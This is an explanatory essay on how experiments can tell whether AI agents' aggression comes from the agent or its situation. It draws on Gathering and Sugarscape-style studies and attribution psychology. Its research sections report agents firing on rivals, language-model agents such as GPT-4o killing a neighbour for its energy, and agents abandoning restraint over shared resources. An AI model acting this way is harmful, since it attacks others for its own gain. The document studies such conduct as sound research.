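# Experimental designs for separating AI agents' dispositions from situational pressures in conflict

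## Dispositions, situations and how their effects are told apart

AI agents that share an environment sometimes attack one another, block one another from a resource, or escalate a dispute. An agent here is any AI system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, from a small neural network in a grid game to a large language model that runs software tools. The cause may lie in the agent, its situation, or the combination of the two. The remedy depends on the cause, because retraining one model does little about a shortage that would push any model into conflict. Researchers try to separate the causes with experiments that vary either the agent or the situation while keeping the other the same.

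In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two neural-network players collect apples for one point each in a game called Gathering. Either player could also fire a beam, which earned no points but removed the rival for a while after two hits. Suppose apples are scarce and one player fires on the other. That player may be disposed to fire on rivals wherever it meets them, even when apples are plentiful. Or the shortage may be the cause, because removing the rival frees up the few apples there are, and almost any player that learns from reward would come to fire. A recording of that one match is consistent with both explanations.

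The accounts differ on whether this agent would fire in other situations and whether another agent would fire in this one. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations, carried by whatever part of the agent the experimenter holds fixed. A *situational pressure* is a feature outside the agent that makes aggression more likely, such as scarcity, a hostile co-player, a deadline or a payoff for striking first. The range is part of what defines a disposition. For example, a player that fires whenever apples run short, on any map and against any rival, has a disposition to fire under scarcity, which is narrower than a disposition to fire. Any combination of answers to the two questions is possible. If this agent fires only in this situation, and no other agent fires in it, then neither the agent nor the situation alone explains the shot.

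### Where the agent ends

Both questions need a boundary between the agent and its situation, which can be drawn in several places for an AI agent. The lowest level is a learning rule, the procedure that adjusts a neural network from experience. Its settings include the size of the network and the discount factor, which determines how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Learning produces the trained weights, the numbers that determine the network's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A language-model agent also has a prompt, a text that gives it a task and perhaps a role or a record of earlier events.

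A situation during training can become a disposition at test. Leibo and colleagues trained players with the same learning rule in games with few apples or many. In that comparison, scarcity is the situation and an aggressive policy is its product. They then used policies trained with few apples as ready-made aggressors in matches against policies trained with many. In those matches, the aggression is a disposition of the player. The weights were the same in both uses, but the researchers had changed what they varied and what they held fixed. So "scarcity made it aggressive" and "it is an aggressive agent" can both be true of one policy, because the first describes what the learning rule does under scarcity and the second describes the weights. A *transfer test* measures how much of the old behaviour persists when a trained policy runs, without further learning, in an environment other than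 the one that shaped it.

Prompts are harder to classify as disposition or situation, and researchers disagree about them. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, divide the sources of behaviour into a foundational layer (architecture, memory, attention and representation) and a modulation layer (roles, objectives, interaction with others and governance rules). A pattern that persists when prompts and roles change probably comes from the foundational layer, while one that changes with them comes from the modulation layer. On this scheme, an assigned personality is not part of the foundational layer. If a model attacks only after reading that it is a ruthless trader, the instruction is part of the situational pressure.

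Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, treat a persona as part of the agent rather than the situation. In their view, a persona prompt has the model play a different agent, so a change in its values is expected and is little evidence about the effect of context. They left personas out and varied the task instead, asking for the same choices inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) also treats the persona as part of the agent. It uses eight persona texts, with 50 simulated agents for each, to create different attitudes to risk, and then compares the agents under a low-threat and a high-threat predator. Persona texts are an imprecise way to set risk attitudes. When the experimenters tried descriptions in the style of the Big Five personality traits instead, the agents' risk attitudes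 covered a narrower range (0.07 to 0.92 on the study's scale, against 0.00 to 1.35), and measures of how the agents learned also changed.

Whether a persona prompt counts as part of the agent or part of the situation can reverse a study's conclusion. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for scoring how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, tested five language models with each of five personas: neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. If the persona counts as situation, then the situation dominates. But if each pairing of model and persona counts as a separate agent, all of the variance lies between agents, because nothing else varied. Both interpretations are legitimate but suit different purposes, so anyone making a claim about an agent's disposition needs to state what was held fixed. A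 developer who wants to know what a model will do under any customer's instructions should hold the weights fixed and treat the prompt as situation, while someone auditing a finished product with a fixed system prompt should hold both fixed.

### Covariation: consensus, distinctiveness, consistency

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that an observer uses three sorts of information to explain a response, such as John laughing at a comedian. *Consensus* concerns other people, in this case whether almost everyone laughs at this comedian. *Distinctiveness* concerns other objects, here whether John laughs at this comedian and hardly any other. *Consistency* concerns other occasions, here whether John has nearly always laughed at him before. Kelley compared this reasoning to an analysis of variance, the statistical method that divides differences in an outcome among the factors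 that varied.

*The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) tested the scheme on Yale undergraduates. Sixty-four of them read about 16 events, each with information on whether consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were high or low, and 23 others read only the events. When consensus and distinctiveness were low and consistency was high, students attributed 86% of events to the person, compared with 24% in the group without this information. When all three were high, they attributed 61% to the stimulus, compared with 18% in that group. When consistency was low, they tended to attribute events to the particular circumstances.

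Mixed patterns were also informative. In one event, Ralph tripped over Joan's feet while dancing. If hardly anyone else trips over Joan, and Ralph trips over hardly anyone else, the cause is something about the pair, which McArthur calls a true interaction. If everyone trips over Joan and Ralph trips over everyone, either dancer alone would have been enough to cause the trip.

Kelley's scheme describes how observers reason, and McArthur's percentages measure students' judgements, which could be wrong. The same three comparisons can test causes when an experimenter sets the conditions instead of hearing about them. AI agents suit such tests unusually well because an experimenter can run identical weights through the same moment hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person.

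| Kelley's information | Question about an attack | Matching design |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Do other agents attack in this situation? | Give the same conflict to several models |
| Distinctiveness | Does this agent hold back in other situations? | Keep the agent; change the scarcity, the payoffs or the co-player |
| Consistency | Does the attack recur when this agent meets this situation again? | Repeat the run with new random seeds or fresh samples of the model's output |

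The *focal agent* is the agent whose behaviour needs explaining, and the *co-player* is the agent it meets. The co-player counts as part of the focal agent's situation, even though it is also an agent. Cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately, is therefore a distinctiveness test in which the co-player's training history changes.

McArthur also found a reason to distrust explanations based on a single incident. The students who were given no extra information had to explain everyday events, such as Sue being afraid of a dog or someone mistranslating a sentence. Across four such events, they attributed what happened to the person 35 times and to the stimulus, such as the dog or the sentence, three times. McArthur could find no logical ground for this and concluded that people are biased towards explanations based on the person. Someone who reads one transcript of a language model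 sabotaging a rival is in much the same position as those students. It is less certain that the bias is general. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) doubts that people always underrate situations, and points out that costly attempts to change behaviour by changing the situation often disappoint their designers.

### The person–situation debate and the idea of a strong situation

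Psychologists spent decades arguing over whether the person or the situation matters more. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation across situations was only about 0.14. In a 1968 book, Walter Mischel had gathered many such results and put the usual correlation between a trait measured by questionnaire and behaviour measured some other way at 0.20 to 0.30. Many colleagues read the book as an attack on the idea of personality. Funder, who considers the debate over, notes that a later estimate raised the upper limit to 0.40, and that some of the best-known effects of situations are of similar size. Funder and Mischel both reject the assumption that whatever the person explains, the situation cannot. Mischel gives the example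 of two people with the same average level of aggression. One bullies those below him and is friendly to those above, and the other does the reverse. A score averaged over situations would be the same for both. This is an *interaction effect*, in which the effect of a situation depends on which agent is in it. Such patterns are real but harder to measure reliably than averages. Funder cites an analysis in which people's overall tendencies had a stability of around 0.80 and their individual patterns across situations about 0.30.

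The debate also popularised the idea of a *strong situation*, one in which nearly all agents behave alike, which hides any differences between them. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Social-Cognitive Approach* gives the example of a funeral, where almost everyone looks sombre. Similarly, if five AI models all attack when only one of two agents can survive, we learn a lot about the effect of that situation but very little about whether the models are alike. This does not mean that personality determines behaviour whenever the pressure drops. *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (Cooper and Withey, 2009) traced the origins of the belief that personality matters most in weak situations and least in strong ones, and found a gap between that belief and the evidence for it.

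Researchers now make the same argument about language models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that many moral benchmarks assume a model has stable values to measure. Trhlik and colleagues found evidence against a similar assumption. They collected over 1.2 million paired choices from five models and found that the writing task significantly changed a model's preferences among countries in 37% of 300 comparisons. In a separate exercise, the models weighed outcomes against each other, such as lives in one region against lives in another, and the implied exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. However, the broad ordering of outcomes across categories remained stable, so the findings are stronger evidence against fine-grained values stored in the weights than against models having values at all.

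Evidence on the other side comes from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which extracted six behavioural factors from records of agents working on 12 tasks and tested their stability by leaving out each task in turn. The factors include an "energetic" habit of narrating one's own checking and an "absolutist" tendency to use words like *never*. A model could have these regularities of working style without any settled tendency towards aggression. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) leaves open whether models have stable dispositions beyond those that developers train into them, and what would count as an individual model. For experiments on conflict, it seems safest to demonstrate a disposition anew in each experiment by testing the model across a range of situations.

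### Additive effects and interactions in numbers

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as *Y* = τ + *s*(*X*) + ε, where τ is a stable level, *s*(*X*) is a response to the situation, and ε is noise. It then adds a term for a person's particular response to a particular context. A table of four numbers can show whether an experiment needs that extra term.

The figures below are invented. Each is an *attack rate per opportunity*, the number of attacks divided by the number of times an attack was possible. Attacks are counted this way because a player that has just removed its rival from the game has nobody left to attack. Leibo and colleagues similarly divided the number of beam shots by the time both players were in the game.

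| | Scarce | Abundant | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Model B | 60% | 0% | +60 points |

Here scarcity raises the attack rate by 60 points for both models, and model A attacks 20 points more often than model B whether apples are scarce or plentiful. Because the effects are additive, we can say that scarcity raises aggression and, separately, that A is the more aggressive model.

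| | Scarce | Abundant | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

In this table, scarcity adds 60 points to A's rate and nothing to B's. The averages are misleading because scarcity adds 30 points across both models and A exceeds B by 30 points across both conditions, but no single comparison shows a 30-point difference. Subtracting one model's scarcity effect from the other's measures the interaction, which is (80 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 60 points here and (80 − 20) − (60 − 0) = 0 in the earlier table. In Kelley's terms, consensus is low because B keeps to its usual rate under scarcity, and distinctiveness is high because A's rate is much lower amid plenty, as in the example of Ralph and Joan.

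Model A has the same row in both tables, so a researcher who tested only A would learn that scarcity affects it, but not whether scarcity affects models generally. A researcher who compared the two models only when apples were plentiful would, in the interaction case, see 20% for both and report no difference. Researchers need all four cells to separate the explanations. *Machine individuality* (2026) argues more generally that only a fully crossed design, in which every respondent faces every situation, can separate what models share, a model's overall lean, and its reactions to particular situations. When language models rated words, those particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. *EigenBench*'s shares for model and persona, by contrast, add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for their interaction.

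Even with only four cells, whether the effects are additive depends on the scale. In the table with equal effects, scarcity adds 60 points to both models' rates, but no single multiplier describes both changes, because A's rate quadruples from 20% to 80% while B's rises from zero to 60%. Model B's 0% may also be a floor. If B is so placid under abundance that only a shortage could raise its rate above zero, the 20-point gap understates how much it differs from A. A strong situation can similarly hide differences at the top of the scale by pushing two quite different models close to 100%.

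### Payoffs, greed and fear

Scarcity is one way to make aggression pay, and game theory has a notation for the general case. Two agents each choose to show restraint or to attack, which the literature calls cooperating and defecting. *R* is the reward each receives if both show restraint, and *P* the punishment each receives if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets the temptation payoff *T* and the other gets the sucker's payoff *S*. A standard set of values gives the focal agent these payoffs:

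| | Co-player shows restraint | Co-player attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent shows restraint | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| Focal agent attacks | *T* = 4 | *P* = 1 |

A *social dilemma* is a game in which mutual restraint beats mutual aggression, yet each side has a reason to be aggressive. Leibo and colleagues state it as four conditions:

- *R* > *P*: mutual restraint is better than mutual attack (3 > 1).
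- *R* > *S*: mutual restraint is better than being the victim (3 > 0).
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*: mutual restraint is better than an even chance of being attacker or victim (6 > 4).
- *T* > *R*, or *P* > *S*, or both: there is a reason to attack (4 > 3 and 1 > 0).

The last condition contains the two reasons to attack. *Greed* is the gain from exploiting a co-player that shows restraint, *T* − *R*. *Fear* is the loss avoided by attacking a co-player that attacks, *P* − *S*. With the values above, both equal 1 and the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Other values isolate one motive. In Chicken (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *S* = 1, *P* = 0), only greed is present, because answering an attack with an attack gives the worst outcome. In the Stag Hunt (*R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0), only fear is.

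How much an attack shows about an agent's disposition depends on which of these games it is playing. If the co-player shows restraint with probability *p*, the expected gain from attacking is *p*(*T* − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*). In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this equals 1 for every value of *p*, so any agent that plays a single round for its own score will attack, whoever it faces. For such agents the game is a strong situation, and an attack is not evidence of special hostility. Restraint would be more informative, provided the agent has understood the payoffs. In Chicken the gain is 2*p* − 1, so attacking is the better choice only if the co-player will probably show restraint. In the Stag Hunt it is 1 − 2*p*, so attacking is better only if the co-player will probably attack. Two agents with identical aims can therefore behave in opposite ways in the Stag Hunt because they have met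 different partners in the past.

In a game like Gathering, no single move amounts to attacking or showing restraint, since each player takes hundreds of steps, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to whole policies. They measure how aggressive a policy is, use thresholds to class it as cooperating or defecting, and take *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* to be the long-run rewards when such policies meet. The payoff table for a long game therefore depends on the agents as well as the rules. More skilful aggressors could raise *T*, and with it the pressure shown in the table, even with the same map and apples.

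## Varying scarcity during training: the Gathering experiments

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues tested whether scarcity makes agents aggressive by training players with the same learning rule in versions of Gathering that supplied different numbers of apples, then comparing the resulting players. The players were small neural networks that learned the game from scratch, so the results concern the effect of scarcity during training. They are only indirect evidence about how a language model with fixed weights would react to a shortage.

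### The rules and the learners

Two players move around a grid. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. It sees a coloured picture of the grid that extends 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Only apples earn points, and each one grows back a fixed number of steps, N_apple, after a player collects it. The beam travels in a straight line, and two hits put a player out of the game for N_tagged steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

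Each player learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action, given what the player currently sees. After every action the player compares its estimate with

*r* + γ × (the highest estimate among the actions available next),

where *r* is the reward it has just received and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 by default. It then moves the estimate a little towards that figure. Early in training the player acts at random, which lets it try everything. The share of random actions falls to 10% as training goes on, and otherwise the player takes the action with the highest estimate. The two players learn independently, meaning that each treats the other as part of the environment and makes no attempt to model what its rival is learning. Training ran for 40 million steps. Since nobody programmed the players to attack, any firing beyond the random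 actions was there because it had led to apples.

### How to count attacks

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by the *beam-use rate*, which is shots divided by the time both players were in the game. Dividing by the length of the whole episode would understate the aggression of the most effective attackers, because their rivals spend more time out of the game. If a player fires 40 times in 1,000 steps and its rival is out of the game for 600 of them, the rate is 10% over the 400 steps in which there was somebody to hit, but 4% over the whole episode.

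The beam-use rate still only approximates an attack rate per opportunity, because a rival in the far corner of the map counts as an opportunity just as much as one directly ahead. If a shortage brings both players to the same spot to wait for the next apple, they have more chances to hit each other, so part of any rise in beam use may come from being closer together. Also, because one in ten actions during training is chosen at random from eight, a player with no use for the beam would still fire on about 1.25% of its steps.

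### Scarcity and the length of removal

The researchers varied N_apple and N_tagged and plotted the beam-use rate after training. Players became highly aggressive in worlds where apples grew back slowly or where two hits removed a rival for a long time. They became less aggressive where apples were plentiful and removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the beam-use rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

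The learning rule was the same in all of these worlds, so it cannot explain why some players became more aggressive than others. The result also shows that aggression can emerge without any reward for hurting a rival.

The second manipulation, increasing the length of removal (N_tagged), led to more conflict. Leibo and colleagues call this length the "conflict-cost", but it is a cost to the victim. A longer removal gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, which increases the reward for aggression. It also makes it worse to hold fire against a rival that shoots, so it adds to fear as well as greed.

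A simplified model of the game, which is not from Leibo and colleagues, shows how the two settings combine. Let *a* be the number of apples the map supplies per step and *c* the most that one player can collect per step. When both players are present, each collects the smaller of *c* and *a*/2. A player on its own collects the smaller of *c* and *a*. If landing two hits takes *k* steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, then

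net gain from an attack = N_tagged × [min(*c*, *a*) − min(*c*, *a*/2)] − *k* × min(*c*, *a*/2).

With *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, the net gain in apples is:

| Apples supplied per step | Rival removed for 25 steps | Rival removed for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (plentiful) | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | +1.00 |
| 0.1 (scarce) | +0.75 | +2.00 |

In the plentiful world, both players already collect as fast as they can, so removing the other player gains nothing, however long the removal lasts. At the middle level of scarcity, firing increases a player's reward only if the removal is long. In the scarce world, it does so even if the removal is short. Scarcity and removal time therefore both work by changing how much a player gains by firing, and a player that simply learns from reward would respond to either one. We don't need to assume it has a special reaction to shortage.

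Scarcity may also have affected each player indirectly, through the other player's behavior. Both players learned at the same time, so one might have started firing to get more apples, and the other might have learned to fire because it was under attack. The beam-use rate of a pair trained together combines these effects, so the experiment measures how scarcity affects a pair of learners.

### Keeping the world and changing the learner

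Leibo and colleagues also kept the environment the same and changed the learner. They varied its discount factor, the size of its network, and the size of the batch of stored experience it learns from (1,000,000 steps compared with the default 100,000).

The experiments varied the training conditions in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Hunting alone is the uncooperative behaviour. A larger bonus for hunting together and a larger capture distance each led to more joint captures, much as the supply of apples affected what agents learned in Gathering. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. In some runs they met first and then hunted together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

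| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More firing | More hunting alone | In Gathering, the apples gained by removing a rival come later |
| More stored experience | Less firing | Less hunting alone | Players get better at dodging; wolves get better at coordinating |
| Larger network | More firing | Less hunting alone | A larger network can learn the harder behaviour, which differs between the games |

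The discount factor matters because a player that fires gives up a few steps of collecting now for a period alone with the apples later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78 of an apple now. With a factor of 0.9, it would be worth only about 0.07, and firing would rarely look worthwhile.

However, when apples were very abundant, even players with high discount factors did not learn to attack. Apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, so a player gained nothing by removing the other, however much it valued the future. This is an interaction effect, because the discount factor changes aggression only when apples are scarce enough. Very abundant apples also create a strong situation, which hides the difference between the learners.

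In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the same experiments, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report that agents with larger networks fired more often than agents with smaller ones at every level of scarcity. Scarcity therefore cannot fully explain how aggressive an agent becomes.

### Peaceful or just bad at aiming

Larger networks fired more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, so the network-size result does not show that more capable learners are more hostile. If size made players selfish, we would expect larger networks to hunt alone more often in Wolfpack too.

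Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, collecting apples hardly depends on what the rival does, but attacking a rival requires tracking a moving target, lining up the beam and hitting twice. Aggression is therefore harder to learn, and a small network may fail to learn it. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a wolf has to take account of where its partner is. In each game, the larger network did more of the harder behaviour.

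This confounds any claim about disposition. A low beam-use rate could mean that firing would not have benefited the player, or that it would have but the player never learned to hit anything. Counting misses as well as hits doesn't solve the problem. A player whose shots always miss never gets the map to itself, so its estimate of the value of firing stays low and it stops firing. By the end of training, its beam-use rate looks the same as that of a player with no reason to fire.

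The batch-size result raises a similar problem. Leibo and colleagues think extra experience improves a player's dodging more than its aim. If so, a player may fire less because its rival has become hard to hit, which depends partly on the rival.

This confound also affects the scarcity result. A player in a world full of apples has little reason to practise aiming, so players from scarce and abundant worlds probably differ in skill as well as in how often they choose to fire. An experimenter could check by giving the peaceful players a point for every hit for a while. If a small network then learned to aim, inability would be a poor explanation for its earlier peacefulness. The experimenter could also widen the beam until any player could hit with it, and see whether the gap between small and large networks closes.

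### Testing a finished policy in another world

The Gathering experiments show that the same learning rule can produce peaceful or aggressive policies, depending on the environment in which an agent trains. They do not show whether a trained agent's aggression depends on current scarcity. An aggressive agent trained where apples are scarce might fire only when it sees few apples, or it might keep firing even when apples are plentiful.

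A transfer test could decide between these. The experimenter trains several players in a scarce world and several in an abundant one, then freezes their weights and switches off the random actions. Each player then plays at every level of scarcity, always against the same co-player. A simple co-player that collects apples and never fires would be a good choice, because it gives nobody a reason to shoot back. The outcome is the number of shots per step with both players in the game. Some possible results are:

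| Trained with few apples | Trained with many apples | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fires whether apples are scarce or plentiful now | Rarely fires in either | Training under scarcity left a broad disposition to attack |
| Fires only when apples are scarce now | Rarely fires in either | Training under scarcity left a narrower disposition to attack during shortages |
| Fires only when apples are scarce now | Fires only when apples are scarce now | Both policies respond to present scarcity, wherever they trained |

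The policies in the 2017 experiments choose each action from the current image alone. They have no access to the respawn time and no memory of how long the last apple took to return, so the only present scarcity they can respond to is the number of apples in view. This allows an easier check, using recordings from a single world to compare how often a player fires when it can see many apples and when it can see few.

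Skill is a confound here too. A frozen player from the abundant world may not fire in the scarce one because it never learned to aim, and it can no longer learn. A separate test of aiming would help with this problem. The player may also behave oddly because the scarce world looks unlike anything it saw in training, and testing several intermediate levels of scarcity would help with that.

Leibo and colleagues came close to running this test. To build their payoff tables, they replayed fully trained policies from the extreme worlds at each level of scarcity and removal time. But they reported the rewards from those matches, not how often the players fired.

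Two other studies offer partial evidence that aggression can outlast the conditions that produced it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) followed a group of players throughout training in a related apple game. They first became better at finding apples, which depleted the supply until they collected less than half as many per episode as when they had moved at random. They began shooting each other when apples were scarce, then learned to do so "in situations of greater and greater abundance". This is consistent with a habit spreading beyond its original cause. But the players were still learning, and shooting when apples were plentiful may still have benefited the shooter, because a smaller group puts less pressure on the supply. Separating a leftover habit from a newly learned one would require testing the players with their policies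 frozen.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, provides the other example. In one of its games, players claim resources by painting them. The designers wanted an aggressive opponent, so they trained a player alongside others that received extra reward for zapping. That player became aggressive even though it received no such reward. When it visits a group of eight new players, it frequently attacks them and tries to take their resources. Its aggression carried over to new players, but the designers intended this, and the example does not involve a change in the abundance of resources.

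### What researchers have done with Gathering since

The name "Gathering" now covers more than one game, and the games differ in what determines scarcity. In the 2017 version, each apple returns after a fixed time, so the experimenter sets the supply. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, use the name for a game in which apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, so players can cause a shortage by collecting too much. Because scarcity in such a game depends partly on how the agents behave, a correlation between scarcity and aggression would not show which caused the other.

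Games with this kind of regrowth are also known as Harvest or Commons Harvest. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses one with a beam that temporarily removes players, and notes that in earlier work the apples lasted because players excluded their rivals, not because anyone showed restraint. A healthy supply of apples is therefore poor evidence that the agents are peaceful.

In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) considered varying scarcity to produce more and less cooperative policies for Gathering. They objected that changing the abundance of apples requires a thorough understanding of the environment and the ability to modify the game. Instead, they changed the learner's reward, giving each player its own points plus a fraction of the other player's. A fraction of 0 produces a selfish player, and a fraction of 1 produces a player that maximises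 the total. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social-dilemma games for reinforcement learning, likewise compares training on individual reward with training on a common reward.

A more recent experiment combines scarcity with learning, though it does not measure attacks. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them. Scarcity, individual reinforcement learning, and the mix of models could each be varied separately. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning increased the risk of overload, in which more agents try to use the resource than it can serve. As in Gathering, learning had worse effects under scarcity. But overloading a resource differs from attacking a rival, because an agent can help overload a resource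 without knowing that the others exist.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends Commons Harvest with hidden rules about how apples regrow and what they are worth, giving about 60 million possible sets of rules. Eight language models played in teams of five copies. Their weights did not change, but each agent kept notes over five trials in the same world. Every team eventually used up the apples. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September 2026, made them last much longer than other teams did, especially in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of the Claude agents concluded that saving apples was not worthwhile because the others would take them. Experience in one world can therefore reduce restraint even without retraining. The same suite could support a much larger version of the 2017 experiment, but Guo and colleagues describe training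 agents that adapt to its hidden rules as an open challenge.

### Language models that write the policy

In another line of work, a language model writes the player's policy as a computer program. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a description of Gathering and asked for a Python function that chooses an action at each step. Ten players all ran the same function on a map with about 120 places for apples. The model then received its code and the results and revised the program, for three rounds in all. One version of the feedback contained only the average reward per player. The other added four social measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

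The table shows the average number of apples that the whole group collected per step:

| Feedback | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Reward only | 3.47 | 4.58 |
| Reward and social measures | 3.53 | 4.59 |

Apples took 25 steps to grow back, so the map could supply at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs collected nearly all of them, while a simple program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires collected 1.29 per step.

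Players collected about as many apples under either kind of feedback, but the example programs that Gallego published are very different. With reward-only feedback, a model divided the map into strips and wrote elaborate rules for combat. Under these rules, a player always fired at a rival straight ahead if one more hit would remove it, chased rivals that had already been hit, and fired at anyone within two squares. With the social measures added, a model assigned each square to the player who could reach it soonest, and no player ever fired.

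This is not conclusive evidence that the feedback decides whether a model writes aggressive code. The programs come from representative runs, so they don't show how often each kind of feedback produced combat rules. The feedback also described peace as the absence of aggressive firing, with a higher score meaning less aggression. The model was told to maximise reward and given the scores only as information, but a score called "peace" may still have suggested that a less aggressive program was wanted.

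A bigger problem is that every player runs the same program and the model's goal is the average reward. Removing a rival removes another copy of the same program, which does not raise the average. A follow-up paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), states explicitly that with one shared program, the dilemma between individual players becomes a coordination problem. The peaceful programs are therefore not evidence that a model would hold back when it could gain by attacking. The combat rules are strange for the same reason, since they waste steps that could go to collecting apples. The model may have misunderstood the task or followed ideas about how such games usually go. The instructions may have contributed, as they described the beam as a way to remove "rivals" and offered a ready-made function called "exploitative_action".

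Writing programs reduces one of the problems with the 2017 experiments, because the model could use ready-made functions to find targets and did not have to learn to aim by trial and error. But a lack of skill can still make the results hard to interpret. In the four-player follow-up, the programs Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with the initial setup collected only 0.03 apples per step, or about 30 in a whole episode. We can learn very little about restraint from programs that bad at finding apples. The figure rose to 2.52 apples per step after a coding agent rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions.

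Gallego kept both the respawn time and the removal time at 25 steps, so these experiments do not test the effect of scarcity. A version that did would give each player its own program and score, ask the models to write programs for worlds with different respawn times, and then run each finished program in all of the worlds as a transfer test. Anyone can also read the programs. In the published combat rules, the conditions for firing depend on how close a rival is and whether it has already taken a hit. None depends on how many apples are left, so a player following those rules would fire just as readily in a world full of apples.

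## Varying scarcity for language-model agents that are already trained

The players in Gathering learned how to respond to scarcity during the experiment, but a language model is already trained when the experiment begins. An experimenter can therefore keep its weights fixed and change only the environment described to it. If the model attacks more often when food is scarce than when it is plentiful, the difference is a response to its present situation.

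The model knows that world only through text. A Gathering player saw fewer apples in its picture of the grid, whereas a language model reads that it has 20 units of energy or that there is no food nearby. Making food scarce therefore also changes the wording of the prompt, which may have its own effect. The choice of what information to include may also affect behaviour. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), attacks on neighbours almost tripled when agents could see how much their neighbours had. Part of that rise may be because agents had more opportunities to attack, since simulations lasted longer with this information. In 39 of the 48 runs without it, nearly every agent was dead by the end.

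### Two agents with no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents search a landscape for sugar. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step when it stays still and 2 when it moves, and it dies if it runs out. It can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. The prompt gives these rules but no goal, not even survival.

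Masumori and Ikegami tested extreme scarcity by starting two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food on the grid. They also ran a version with one extra sentence in the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials with each behaviour.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Shared energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
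| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The sharing figures are for the version without the extra sentence.)

Five of the eight models never attacked, so even this shortage was not a strong situation, and scarcity alone cannot explain GPT-4o's attacks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami count them among the larger models and conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

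It is less clear why the peaceful models held back. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. Searching was sensible because the standard prompt still mentioned energy sources on the grid, and each agent could see only the 5×5 area around it. An agent that held back may have expected to find food rather than accepted that it would die.

### Six trials per model

Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but it was probably six, because every percentage in their results is a multiple of one sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy in 16.7% of trials, with a mean of 0.333 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials would produce exactly those figures if the model shared twice in one trial and never in the other five, but no set of results from twelve trials would.

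In six trials per condition, GPT-4o attacked five times without the "game" sentence and once with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve trials contain an attack, and 74 of them put at least five attacks in the same condition, so the two-sided p-value is 74/924, or about 0.08. The drop from 83.3% to 16.7% is therefore only weak evidence that the sentence mattered.

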